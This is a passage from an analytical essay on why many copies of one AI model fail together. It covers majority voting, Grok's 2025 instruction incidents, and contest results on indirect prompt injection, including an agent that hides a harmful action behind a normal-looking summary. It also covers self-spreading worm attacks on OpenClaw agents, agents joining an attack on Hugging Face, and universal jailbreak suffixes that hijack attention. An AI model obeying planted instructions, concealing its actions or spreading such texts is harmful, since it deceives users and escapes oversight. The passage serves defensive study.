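| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.000001 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.729 |

The majority rule reduces failures on inputs where $p$ is below one half and increases them where it is above, and an average failure rate can hide the increase. Suppose one input in 10,000 is a trigger with $p = 0.9$, and all others have $p = 0.01$. Majority voting among three copies lowers the average failure rate from about 1% to 0.04%, but raises the failure rate on the trigger from 90% to about 97%. The correlation between failures also rises, from about 0.008 between single copies to 0.24 between groups of three, because voting removes most of the scattered failures and leaves the shared ones.

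Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, treats random failures and failures triggered by particular inputs as separate problems. Reliability amplification starts with an agent that has a small chance of failing on any input and tries to make that chance smaller. In his basic scheme, three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals they approve. A failure rate of $\varepsilon$ could then fall to roughly $\varepsilon^2$, because two good agents could outvote one bad one. Security amplification tries to make it harder to find the rare inputs on which an agent is very likely to fail.

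Christiano's simplest example of a security failure is a "magic phrase", where an agent fails badly whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". Other copies would read the same words and fail too, so a vote between them can't help. He also argues that imitation doesn't remove such weaknesses. People behave badly on some inputs, perhaps because of a threat, a trick or a misleading argument, and a competent imitator would behave badly on the same inputs. Better imitation could therefore make a quantilizer's base distribution more reliable on ordinary inputs without making it any more secure.

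Even reliability amplification requires the good copies to agree. Christiano imagines an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. Two copies that both pick good answers will usually pick different ones, and unless each can recognise the other's answer as good, there may be no way to get the failure rate below 1%. This matters for open-ended work, where a task may have thousands of acceptable solutions.

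Tests of voting match the arithmetic. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting made a small Qwen model less accurate on 56.6% of 198 hard science problems, and a small Llama model less accurate on 65.7%. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy improved greatly on a few problems. An operator who looked only at these averages would conclude that voting helped slightly, and would miss that it reduced accuracy on most of the problems.

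*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) splits the items by how often a single call was right. When GPT-OSS-120B judged coding work, it was usually wrong on 19.8% of the items. It got 10.5% of those right with one vote and 2.4% with a majority of seven. The published figure for nine votes is necessarily zero, because the same nine runs determined which items belonged in the group. That selection also causes part of the decline from one to seven votes, so the formula is better evidence here than the exact percentages.

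An operator can't predict from average accuracy alone whether voting will raise or lower accuracy. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) compares populations of questions on which a single call is correct 75% of the time on average. As votes are added, accuracy stays constant in one population, falls quickly in another, and elsewhere dips and then recovers. The results differ because the chance of a correct answer varies across questions in a different way in each population.

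If copies nearly always agree, extra votes have almost no effect. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models stood in for individual voters. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one did not improve representation for the worst-served group of voters.

Majority voting helped agents little in Mehta's main experiment, which had 8,000 runs on 200 questions. A majority vote over three runs improved accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.5 for GPT-5 and 0.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Mehta's explanation is that an agent that starts with the wrong search tends to follow it to a wrong answer. About 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's were on questions where the model took at most two different routes in ten runs and its majority answer was wrong.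 The true figures may be lower, because on the hardest questions about 30% of these consistent errors were correct answers in a different form, such as "and" for "&".

Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better. It raised accuracy to 87–88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini reached only 73%. A unanimity rule could considerably reduce harm on a trigger with $p = 0.5$, but with $p = 0.99$ all three copies still fail 97% of the time. The rule also requires an operator who can accept taking no action when the copies disagree.

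### Long tasks that send copies apart

The best objection to this argument is that copies don't keep the same input for long. Random sampling may soon lead one copy to search for a company's accounts and another for its address. They then read different pages, and by the twentieth step they may share little beyond their original instructions, so a trigger that one copy encounters might never reach the others.

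Runs of the same agent on the same task do diverge, often early. Mehta's agents took between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences in ten runs on the same question, depending on the model. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared six models and found that 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps, and that ambiguous tasks produced the most inconsistency. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that small differences in what tools return can make runs diverge even without random sampling, when the model always picks its most likely token.

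The probability argument still applies, with the shared starting input as $x$. If a copy that starts from $x$ reaches the trigger with probability $r$ and fails there with probability $s$, then $p(x)$ is about $rs$, provided nothing else causes failures. Suppose 10,000 copies begin the same research task and, because of random sampling, only 1% of them open a page that makes them fail 90% of the time. About 90 copies fail, compared with about 9,000 if all of them had opened it.

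The protection disappears if the trigger comes before the copies diverge. Standing instructions and documents attached to the original request reach every copy at the first step, and the top result for an obvious first search is nearly as bad. Mehta found that the runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions for Llama, but on only 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Divergence would therefore have given the least protection against an early trigger in Claude and GPT-5, the two most accurate models in the test.

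Divergence also makes little difference if most routes lead to the same input. Copies that plan a trip in different ways may all finish on the same airline's payment page, where $r$ is close to 1 regardless of the earlier steps. Standing instructions stay in the input throughout the task, so a longer task gives a moderate trigger more chances to work. If the instructions give a copy a 5% chance of harmful action at each step, and the draws at different steps are independent, about 92% of copies will have done harm within 50 steps.

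An older result that Mehta cites gives a rough idea of how often repeated runs of the same task end differently. On τ-bench, a test in which agents use tools while dealing with a user, GPT-4o succeeded on 60% of single attempts. If the task alone determined the outcome, the chance of eight successes in a row on the same task would also be 60%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance, it would be 1.7%. The actual figure was 25%, so the outcome depended heavily, but not entirely, on the task. These were ordinary failures, and runs that encounter a strong trigger could have the same outcome much more often.

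Christiano suggested defending against the magic phrase by dividing an input among many agents, so that no single agent reads the whole text, and having them behave partly at random. An attacker would then have to steer the agents into producing the phrase themselves, which is harder when their intermediate messages are unpredictable. He later added that this method could not work on its own, but he still considered the general approach plausible.

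For a quantilizer, each separate selection in a long task loosens the bound on expected cost, just as each extra copy does. Shah suggests treating the whole sequence of actions as one action and drawing it once. But the copies then all choose their plans from the same starting input. If $q = 0.01$ and harmful plans make up the highest-ranked 1% of the base distribution for that input, every copy picks a harmful plan before the copies can diverge.

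Copies that have diverged may still end up reading the same trigger. This couldn't happen through one of Mehta's runs affecting another, because each searched a fixed set of documents that no run could change, but it could happen among copies that work in the same company's files. One copy might find a trigger late in its run, on a page that no other copy would have opened, and paste the text into a shared record that thousands of others read next.

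## Finding shared triggers in instructions, surroundings and documents

An operator who wants to find such a text before it spreads needs a list of what the copies read in common. One way to make it is to record everything that a sample of running copies reads before each action, split the record by source (an instruction file, a tool's description, a web page) and count how many copies read each piece. Configuration files alone are not enough, because other software may add text to the input before it reaches the model. A page that three copies read last week may also be the top search result next week, so besides the counts, the list should include who can change each item and how many copies would read the change.

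### What copies read in common

Within one service, the usual shared inputs run roughly from the most to the least widely read:

| Shared input | Copies it reaches | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Every copy in the service | The operator's staff |
| Tool descriptions and add-ons | Every copy that has the tool | The tool's publisher |
| State of the working environment | Every copy that works in the same files or systems | Administrators, colleagues and often the copies themselves |
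| Popular web pages and files | Every copy whose task leads there | The owner, and anyone who can post a comment or review |
| Messages from other copies | At first, only the copies in one channel | Anyone who can post in the channel |

How widely copies share their standing instructions depends on the product. One set of standing instructions governs all the replies that Grok, xAI's chatbot, posts on the social network X. By contrast, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, had more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026, and each loads its owner's instruction files at the start of every session (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, *AgentWorm*, 2026). A bad edit to one of those files therefore affects one instance.

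A copy learns what a tool does and how to use it from the tool's description. The same description can reach more copies than any single operator's instructions, because unrelated companies may use the same tool. OpenClaw's add-ons, known as skills, come from a public marketplace where any user can publish one after an automated malware scan, with no compulsory code review. Someone the owners don't know can therefore change what thousands of their agents read.

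The working environment includes shared folders, installed software, error messages and whatever earlier copies left behind. It can contain a trigger that nobody wrote as an instruction. If a password expires overnight, every copy that needs it meets the same obstacle in the morning, and many may try the same unauthorised workaround.

Web pages reach only the copies that look them up, but copies with similar questions tend to run similar searches. Messages reach the fewest copies at first, but they are the only listed input that copies routinely pass on to each other.

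Copies rarely share a whole input. Write $s$ for the part that they share and $u$ for the private part, such as one user's question, and suppose that the private parts are independent of each other. The average failure probability among copies that read $s$ is

$$\bar p(s) = E_u[p(s,u)],$$

and the chance that two given copies both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \bar p^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(\bar p(s)).$$

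This is the earlier formula with $\bar p(s)$ in place of $p(x)$. Copies fail together because of differences between shared parts, since differences between private parts average out across a large fleet. If 10,000 copies read the same $s$, about $10{,}000 \times \bar p(s)$ of them fail, even if every user asked something different.

A shared text can raise $\bar p(s)$ by causing harm whatever the user asks, or only when it is combined with certain private text. Both happened with Grok in 2025.

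### Grok's instructions in 2025

In the first incident, in February, several users found a line in Grok's standing instructions telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI had left those instructions open for users to read. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. He blamed an employee who had made it without asking anyone for confirmation.

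The May incident was easier to notice. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, an employee changed the instructions for Grok's replies on X to direct it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to people who had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Newsday (2025) reported that other users had asked about video games or a streaming service's name change. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about white farmers.

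Golbeck noticed that the replies kept making nearly identical points, although chatbot output is typically random, and concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the answer. A changed instruction is enough to explain this. Each copy still sampled its own wording, but nearly all the likely wordings were now about the same subject. In the formula, $\bar p(s)$ was high because the private part of the input hardly mattered. Its exact value is unknown because the published examples are ones that people found strange enough to share, and calculating a rate would require a count of all Grok's replies that day.

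The episode lasted less than two days and possibly only a few hours. 404 Media says it lasted a few hours on Wednesday, while Newsday dates the fixes to Wednesday and says the replies appeared to have stopped by Thursday. xAI reversed the change and said someone had circumvented its review process for such edits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from editing them without review. It also promised a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems miss, according to Kachwala's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025).

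Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to a separate piece of code put discarded instructions back into Grok's input at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The company saw bad replies the next morning and began to investigate. The update was live for 16 hours, so it ended at about 3 p.m. on July 8, when xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. xAI then removed the old code and restructured the system around it.

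To find the cause, xAI removed or changed parts of Grok's instructions and checked how the replies changed. It blamed three lines. One was an instruction to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another was to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and the third began "Reply to the post just like a human". xAI said that together these lines made Grok reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech.

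The old lines were the same for every copy, but they caused the most harm in threads that already contained extremist posts. Suppose that 2% of threads contain such posts, and that a copy with the bad instructions has a 50% chance of writing a hateful reply in each of those threads and no chance elsewhere. Then $\bar p(s)$ is 1%, and about 100 of 10,000 copies fail at once. A developer who tested the instructions on 100 random threads before release would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

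There is some doubt about which instructions were to blame. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had also edited Grok's public instructions, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to PolitiFact. xAI removed that directive on July 8, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. In a later statement, the company blamed the old lines instead, based on its own experiments, which outsiders cannot repeat on the system as it was that day.

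They couldn't have caught the problem by reading the published instructions either. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, pointed out that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in xAI's published history of the instructions. xAI updated that record by hand. The promise to review edits may not have helped, because a rule about who can edit the instructions does not obviously cover a code change that restores old ones.

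The third of the blamed lines, an instruction to give human-like replies, raises a problem for quantilizers. Their designers want a human-like base distribution, but people who reply to extremist threads are not a random sample of humanity. An imitation model that accurately predicts the next reply in such a thread may therefore give a good deal of probability to a hateful one. If the hateful replies are also the most engaging, a quantilizer that ranks replies by engagement will make them even more likely. xAI's description is consistent with this, since it said that the lines had led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging.

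Other copies of Grok later read about what Grok did on July 8. Grok 4, the version that xAI released that month, has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web. It found a viral meme about Grok having called itself "MechaHitler", according to a company statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Each copy ran its own search for its own user, but the searches led to the same meme. The company also found that Grok 4, when asked what it thought about a topic, looked for what Musk or xAI had said about it. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) dates xAI's response to July 15. To address the problems with these searches, the company again edited the standing instructions, which the copies also share.

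The meme reached many users' copies of Grok because it was popular and because the web had no better answer to the question. Nobody had planted it for Grok to find, but someone who wanted to cause harm could try to create both conditions.

### Instructions planted in documents

When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the assistant may follow a sentence on the page addressed to AI assistants instead of treating it as text to summarise. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for this in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker does not prompt the model directly, but leaves an instruction where the model is likely to find it.

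Ordinary software keeps a program separate from the data it processes, so a spreadsheet doesn't run a customer's name as a command unless somebody has made a mistake. A language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and the text of any page it reads as a single sequence of tokens. Labels can mark where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the model gives them weight only because it has learned to. Training has also taught it to follow instructions in its input. Greshake and colleagues compare letting a model process untrusted text to letting a computer run a stranger's code.

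An agent that ignored every instruction in a document would be unable to do a lot of useful work. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to install software wants it to follow the set-up steps in the accompanying file. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and a planted instruction can resemble the ones that do.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools. They listed public web pages, social media posts, emails and code repositories as possible carriers, and warned that the attacks could affect millions of users. They showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked, though data on this has since come from two large public competitions.

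*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Participants tried to make agents in simulated workplaces break their rules, either by talking to them directly or by planting text in what they read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest limited to planted text, which covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

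| | 2025 contest | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Usual test of success | The agent broke a rule | The agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave no sign of it |

In the 2025 contest, attacks using planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made in direct conversation. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Every model broke every type of rule at least once.

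The success rates in the 2026 report ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates do not show an improvement on the 2025 figure of 27.1%, because the models and scenarios were different, the 2025 figure is per session, and the later contest usually required concealment as well as harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its final answer also passed the concealment test.

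Users complained about Grok because they could see what it had posted. In one of the scenarios, however, an agent marks an important email as read and conceals this by giving its user a normal-looking summary, so the user has nothing to report. Thousands of copies in a fleet could do the same before anyone connected the cases.

The average rates also don't show how well the successful attacks worked. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of them on every model, including the one each had originally fooled. For each of the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had originally fooled it worked again. A rerun on the same model is about as close as these experiments come to a second copy reading the same document.

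The rerun rate, $r$, also gives a rough value for the correlation between copies, because it approximates the chance that a second copy fails once one has failed. The earlier formulas for that chance and for the correlation then give

$$\rho = \frac{r - \bar p}{1 - \bar p}.$$

For Claude Opus 4.5, $\bar p$ is about 0.005 and $r$ is at least 0.5, so $\rho$ is at least about 0.5. A typical planted text had a 1 in 200 chance of working, but a text that had worked on one copy was about a hundred times as likely to work on the next. An operator who multiplied the average rates would estimate a 1 in 40,000 chance that two copies both fail. Using the rerun rate for the second copy gives about 1 in 400.

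This calculation is approximate. Only 44 of the attacks came from Opus 4.5, and the sample took up to nine successes for each model and scenario instead of picking them at random. The average $\bar p$ also covers texts that people wrote as attacks, not ordinary documents. And a rerun rate of 50% could mean that every attack works half the time, or that half of them nearly always work and the rest succeeded once by chance. If 10,000 copies read one of these texts, about 5,000 would fail in the first case, and either almost all or very few would fail in the second.

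A quantilizer's bound is of little use against texts that work this often. These models, however, were trained to follow instructions. Most people consider who is giving an order, and a model that imitated this habit would have a lower $p(x)$ on crude injections, such as a web page telling it to send off the company's files. But an accurate imitation also inherits people's weaknesses, as Christiano pointed out, and forged emails from managers do fool people. A model that has learned from text alone also has to infer who wrote a passage from the passage itself, which the attacker wrote.

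To cause a mass failure, one text has to work on many copies whose private inputs differ. The evidence on this is mixed. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 successful attacks, all written by one participant, that were nearly identical. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 2025 contest produced a similar text that the attacker could reuse by changing only the request. It made Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules in 58% of the scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%, although it was sent as a direct message rather than hidden in a document.

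So one template can cover many tasks, but the attackers in the 2026 contest had information that someone planting text on a public web page would lack. They could see the whole conversation before they wrote anything, and they knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on what a single planted text can do in one turn. An attacker trying to reach thousands of copies has to guess what each one is working on. This is easiest when all the copies have the same job, as when a company uses one agent to sort every incoming invoice.

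Using different models offers limited protection. The 44 attacks that had fooled Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks on weak models transferred much less well to strong ones, and none of those that had fooled Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The 2025 contest showed the same pattern, with especially high transfer between models from the same developer, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns of correlated failures across different AI systems. Participants in both contests could reuse attacks that had worked on another model, which may exaggerate the transfer.

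More capable models were not reliably safer. In the 2026 results, the correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its vulnerability was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores but attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. Newer models can still be much less vulnerable. When the same set of attacks was tried on both models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been a target in the contest. This comparison slightly favors the newer model because some of the attacks were written for the older one.

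The attacks in these contests used plain language. Attackers can also use a computer search to optimise the strings they place in a document, and these strings need not look like instructions.

### Messages that copies pass on

A planted page reaches only the copies that visit it, but a message can spread by itself if it causes each reader to send it on. Greshake and colleagues anticipated this in 2023, when they described an email assistant that reads a planted instruction and then includes it in the emails it writes. They also mentioned a case in which search chatbots cited each other's misinformation, with no attacker involved.

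Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated how a single image could spread harmful behavior among up to a million agents. The agents had different names, genders and personalities, but all ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads text and images. In each round, the agents paired off at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its memory and sent it with a question, and the other answered and stored the image. The experimenters gave one agent an image they had designed to make agents pick it from memory and behave harmfully. After 27 to 31 rounds, almost all of the million agents were behaving harmfully.

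A simple model explains the speed. Let $c_t$ be the share of agents that carry the image at round $t$. Let $\beta$ be the chance that a carrier who asks a question passes the image on successfully, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses it during a round. Then

$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\,c_t(1-c_t) - \gamma c_t.$$

The middle term gives the new carriers. A pair produces one only if the agent who asks has the image and the agent who answers does not, which has probability $c_t(1-c_t)$. The term is halved because there are half as many pairs as agents. While carriers are rare, their number is multiplied by about $1 + \beta/2 - \gamma$ each round, so the image spreads if $\beta$ is more than twice $\gamma$ and dies out otherwise.

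With $\beta = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, for example, the number of carriers at first grows by 20% per round and levels off when about two-thirds of the agents have the image (in general, the fraction is $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$). If $\gamma$ rises to 0.4, the number shrinks by 10% per round from the start. Above the threshold, a larger fleet offers little protection. Gu and colleagues calculate that in the fastest case, where every transfer succeeds and no agent ever loses the image, it would take only about 14 more rounds to spread through a billion agents than through a million.

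Identical weights help to keep $\beta$ high. The same model processes the image at every step, so an image that works on one agent is no less likely to work on later ones unless an agent's private input interferes. In the simulation, different personalities were not enough to stop the spread. Each agent stored a limited number of images and dropped the oldest when full, so a longer memory lowered $\gamma$ and let the image spread more widely.

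Real agents don't pair off at random or show each other pictures every round, and LLaVA-1.5 is a weak model by later standards. In a more realistic test in 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials of unmodified OpenClaw software on an isolated network, using five models. Their attack aimed to make an agent store a harmful text in its own instruction files, act on it in later sessions and pass it to the agents it met. It succeeded in 63% of all trials and in 82% of those where it travelled through a marketplace add-on.

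An agent that stores the text in its standing instructions reads it again at every start. In the earlier model, $\gamma$ is then close to zero until a person cleans the file, so even a low $\beta$ would be enough for the text to spread. Storing the text there also moves it from the bottom of the list of shared inputs, as a message in one channel, to the top.

The longest chains in these trials passed through five agents. They ended mainly because the models changed the text as they rewrote it, until it no longer worked. This is one of the few cases where randomness in a model's output gives some protection against a shared trigger. That randomness helps only when agents have to reproduce the text themselves, since an add-on in a marketplace stays the same however many agents recommend it.

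A limit of five steps in a chain need not hold when each agent writes to several others. If each agent passes the text to two others and it works 63% of the time, every carrier produces 1.26 new ones on average, so the number of carriers grows despite the failures. The text would die out if each agent passed it to only one other. An operator's list should therefore include how many other copies each copy writes to, as well as what it reads.

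OpenClaw already had a sandbox setting that isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, and it stopped the attack completely in these tests. Zhang and colleagues found that the controls that would break the cycle were not switched on in any of the publicly visible configurations they examined. An adapted version of the attack had a similar success rate on Hermes Agent, which other developers had written independently, so the weakness is not limited to OpenClaw.

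*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents on a shared message board joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had similar tasks and could also talk to each other, so the incident does not isolate the effect of a shared input.

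## Adversarial suffixes that work on many requests

A model that refuses a harmful request will sometimes comply when the same request ends with an adversarial suffix, a short string of odd characters and word fragments. These suffixes usually come from a computer search for text that makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a compliant phrase such as "Sure, here's". A reviewer can't tell what a suffix does by reading it.

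For an operator with thousands of copies, the most worrying suffixes are those that work whatever the request. If many copies read one, differences between their users' requests do little to keep them from failing together.

### Universal and transferable suffixes

A suffix is universal if it works on many different requests, and transferable if it works on models it was not built for. The two are easy to confuse because researchers use the word "transfer" for both. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) calls the first intra-model transfer and the second inter-model transfer.

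In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues found short trigger strings that changed the output of language models of the time on many different inputs. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests, searching for suffixes that made compliance more likely across many requests at once. They used open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), the resulting suffixes also worked on commercial systems, including ChatGPT and Claude.

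Whether a suffix transfers between different models matters to an attacker who can't get the target's weights. Within a fleet of identical copies, a suffix works at the same rate on every copy, so transfer makes no difference.

Gupta and colleagues prove something slightly more general with a simplified network. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of internal numbers that the network computes from an input $x$, and let $w$ be the weights that turn this list into an output, so that $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. Now scramble the internal numbers with an invertible matrix $Q$, and adjust the output weights to compensate. The second network computes

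$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{T} w)\cdot\bigl(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\bigr) = w\cdot\phi(x) = f(x).$$

The two networks differ internally but respond identically to every input, so an adversarial text works equally well on both. Scrambling each copy in this way would therefore not protect a company against suffixes. It would give some protection against an attacker who changes the internal numbers directly, because the same change usually has a different effect after scrambling.

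Customised versions of one model may share weaknesses too. Gupta and colleagues compared 13 versions of a Llama model with 3 billion weights, most of which had received different amounts or kinds of extra training. They attacked each version by feeding it optimised numbers in place of words. Many of these attacks worked as well on another version as on the original target, whereas such attacks almost never carried over between independently developed models. The experiment didn't use text suffixes, so it is only indirect evidence that a suffix would carry over. Still, it gives companies that adapt the same base model reason to doubt that their versions fail independently.

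When an operator runs a fleet on an open model, attackers can search for a suffix on that exact model. They can test it on their own machines as often as they like and send it only after it works.

### How a suffix crowds out the request

Even a suffix built for a single request often works on others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

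In the earlier notation, the suffix is the shared part $s$ and the request is the private part $u$. The fraction of requests on which a suffix works then estimates $\bar p(s)$, the average failure probability among copies that read the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so the estimate covers only those.

To see why some suffixes work on so many requests, the researchers looked at the last few tokens before the answer. Chat software adds these tokens to mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. They receive information from earlier in the input through attention, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. This information largely determines how the answer begins.

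Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to these closing tokens. Nearly all the attacks then failed, whereas blocking the suffix's other routes made them fail only occasionally. When they repeated the test with a compliant opening already written into the answer, blocking the same route still stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes, so a suffix must do more than get the model to write "Sure".

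They also ran the experiment in reverse. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests, and copied what attention had delivered to the closing tokens from the successful run into the failed one. This change alone made most of the failed attacks succeed, which is good evidence that these suffixes have their effect at the closing tokens.

The next step was to measure how much of the information there comes from the suffix. Let $Y$ be the total output of attention at the last closing token in one layer of the model, and let $Y_S$ be the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance score is

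$$D_S = \frac{Y_S \cdot Y}{Y \cdot Y}.$$

The scores of all the tokens in the input add up to 1, so a suffix with a score of 0.8 supplies 80% of the output in the direction of the total. The rest of the input, including the request, supplies the other 20%.

Suffixes from the computer search scored more than 1.5 times as high as other endings of similar length, including handwritten orders to comply, and in some layers they accounted for almost all of the output. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. It would explain why the choice of request often matters so little, because by the time the model starts its answer, the suffix has largely displaced the request's influence at the tokens that shape the opening.

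More universal suffixes tend to dominate more strongly. Across 350 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, the rank correlation between universality and average dominance was 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model from Alibaba, it was 0.62 across 100 suffixes. These correlations are moderate, so other properties of a suffix must matter too. The pattern held even among attacks the model refused, so high dominance is probably not just a by-product of success.

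Suppressing the mechanism stopped most of the attacks that had worked. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the 1% of connections from the user's text to the closing tokens that carried the most attention, and cut their strength to a tenth. They tested this on 1,500 attacks per model, chosen so that 60% worked before the change. The success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by at most about two percentage points. However, the suffixes came from searches on the unmodified models, so an attacker who searched on a modified model might find suffixes that still work.

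### What predicts success on another request or model

Ball and colleagues took a different approach to studying the same kind of suffix. They built on work by Arditi and colleagues, who had found a "refusal direction" inside chatbots. This direction is the average of the model's internal numbers over harmful requests minus their average over harmless ones. Adding it to the internal numbers makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

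Ball and colleagues ran the experiment on four open models with 1 to 13 billion weights. For each model, they built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations. They then tested which measurements predicted success.

The best predictor overall was how far the suffix pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction. When the push was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were about 13 times as high on Qwen 2.5 3B, 18 times on Vicuna 13B, 35 times on Llama 2 7B and 3.6 times on Llama 3.2 1B. On Qwen, this would raise a 1% chance of success to about 12%. The request also mattered, and on Vicuna it mattered most when all the measurements were combined. Suffixes were less likely to work on requests that already lay far along the refusal direction.

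On every model, similarity between requests accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the suffixes' success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. An operator who learns that a suffix worked on one kind of request therefore can't assume that unrelated requests are safe.

These findings fit well with those of Ben-Tov and colleagues. If the suffix crowds out the request, less of the request's harmful meaning reaches the closing tokens, and the model's state there should move away from refusal. But most of this evidence is correlational, and when Ball and colleagues reworded requests to change how strongly they matched the refusal direction, the correlation with success was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

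Transfer between models is harder to predict. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly pairs of models arrange the same harmful requests internally. Within a model family, the rank correlation between this similarity and transfer was 0.91. It was −0.34 for pairs from different families, so the more similar pairs shared slightly fewer weaknesses.

Wertheizer and colleagues nevertheless treat shared internal structure as the main explanation for transfer. Similarity alone can't fully explain it, because two models are equally similar in both directions, yet Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen much more often than the reverse. The target's own weakness probably explains a good deal of transfer. When Wertheizer and colleagues tried about 2,000 suffix attacks, most of them built on other models, Mistral-7B complied with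 37%, while the other four targets each complied with between 2% and 5%.

### How many copies would comply

Wertheizer and colleagues also measured universality. They took 15 suffixes and tried each on 29 harmful requests that it was not built for. In a separate test, they built new suffixes directly against each model, one for each of 100 requests. The two tests give very different pictures of the same models:

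| Model | Weights | Success on other requests | Success on the request it was built for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 51.3% | 76% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 14 billion | 5.3% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | under 1% | 2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7 billion | under 1% | 86% |

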